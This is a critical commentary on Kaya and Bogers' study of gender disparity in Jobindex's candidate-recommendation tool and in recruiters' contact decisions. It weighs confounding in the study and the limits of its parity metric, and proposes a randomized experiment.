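Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and the tool together produce the fairest lists. There is good evidence that recruiters reduce the tool's disparity. For the vacancies where recruiters checked the list, the ratio was 0.710 among the tool's top recommendations and 0.854 among the people the recruiters contacted. Both figures come from the same vacancies, so differences between jobs can't explain the gap.

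The claim that checking the list helps recruiters is much weaker. Kaya and Bogers report an advantage of 0.063 over skipping it, but the two averages differ by only 0.041. Recruiters also chose when to check the list, often based on the industry and how hard the vacancy looked. The tool's own ratio was 0.710 for the vacancies where they checked and 0.699 overall, which implies roughly 0.68 where they skipped. Because of that difference of about 0.03, the mix of vacancies could account for most of the recruiters' apparent improvement.

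The ratio doesn't take qualifications into account either. Kaya and Bogers call it conditional demographic parity, the metric that suited the people they had interviewed earlier, but its only condition here is that the candidate's CV was online. Vacancies for electricians would lower the ratio even if recruiters treated every electrician alike, because 81% of the electricians in the database are men. But occupation doesn't explain the whole gap. Among electricians, recruiters contacted women at 59% of the men's rate, and men had the advantage in 85% of job categories, including childcare.

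Contacting candidates more equally did not seem to make them less interested. Vacancies with higher ratios had very slightly more positive replies (a correlation of 0.067). A positive reply shows that a candidate is interested in the job but not whether the employer would want them, and Jobindex doesn't know whom its clients hired.

Kaya and Bogers suggest that careful consideration makes recruiters fairer, because the ratio was higher among the candidates recruiters clicked on than among those they viewed, and higher still among those they contacted. The recruiters may also have guessed candidates' gender from their CVs and tried to balance their lists. The study gave recruiters no fairness information, so neither explanation involves it.

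Jobindex could test the effect of its recommendations by hiding them for a random half of vacancies. Within each half, before recruiters contacted anyone, it could show a random subset of them the ratio for their shortlist, calculated among people with the required qualifications. If those recruiters then changed their shortlists, the company could check which candidates they had added and removed, and whether the added candidates were as well qualified.
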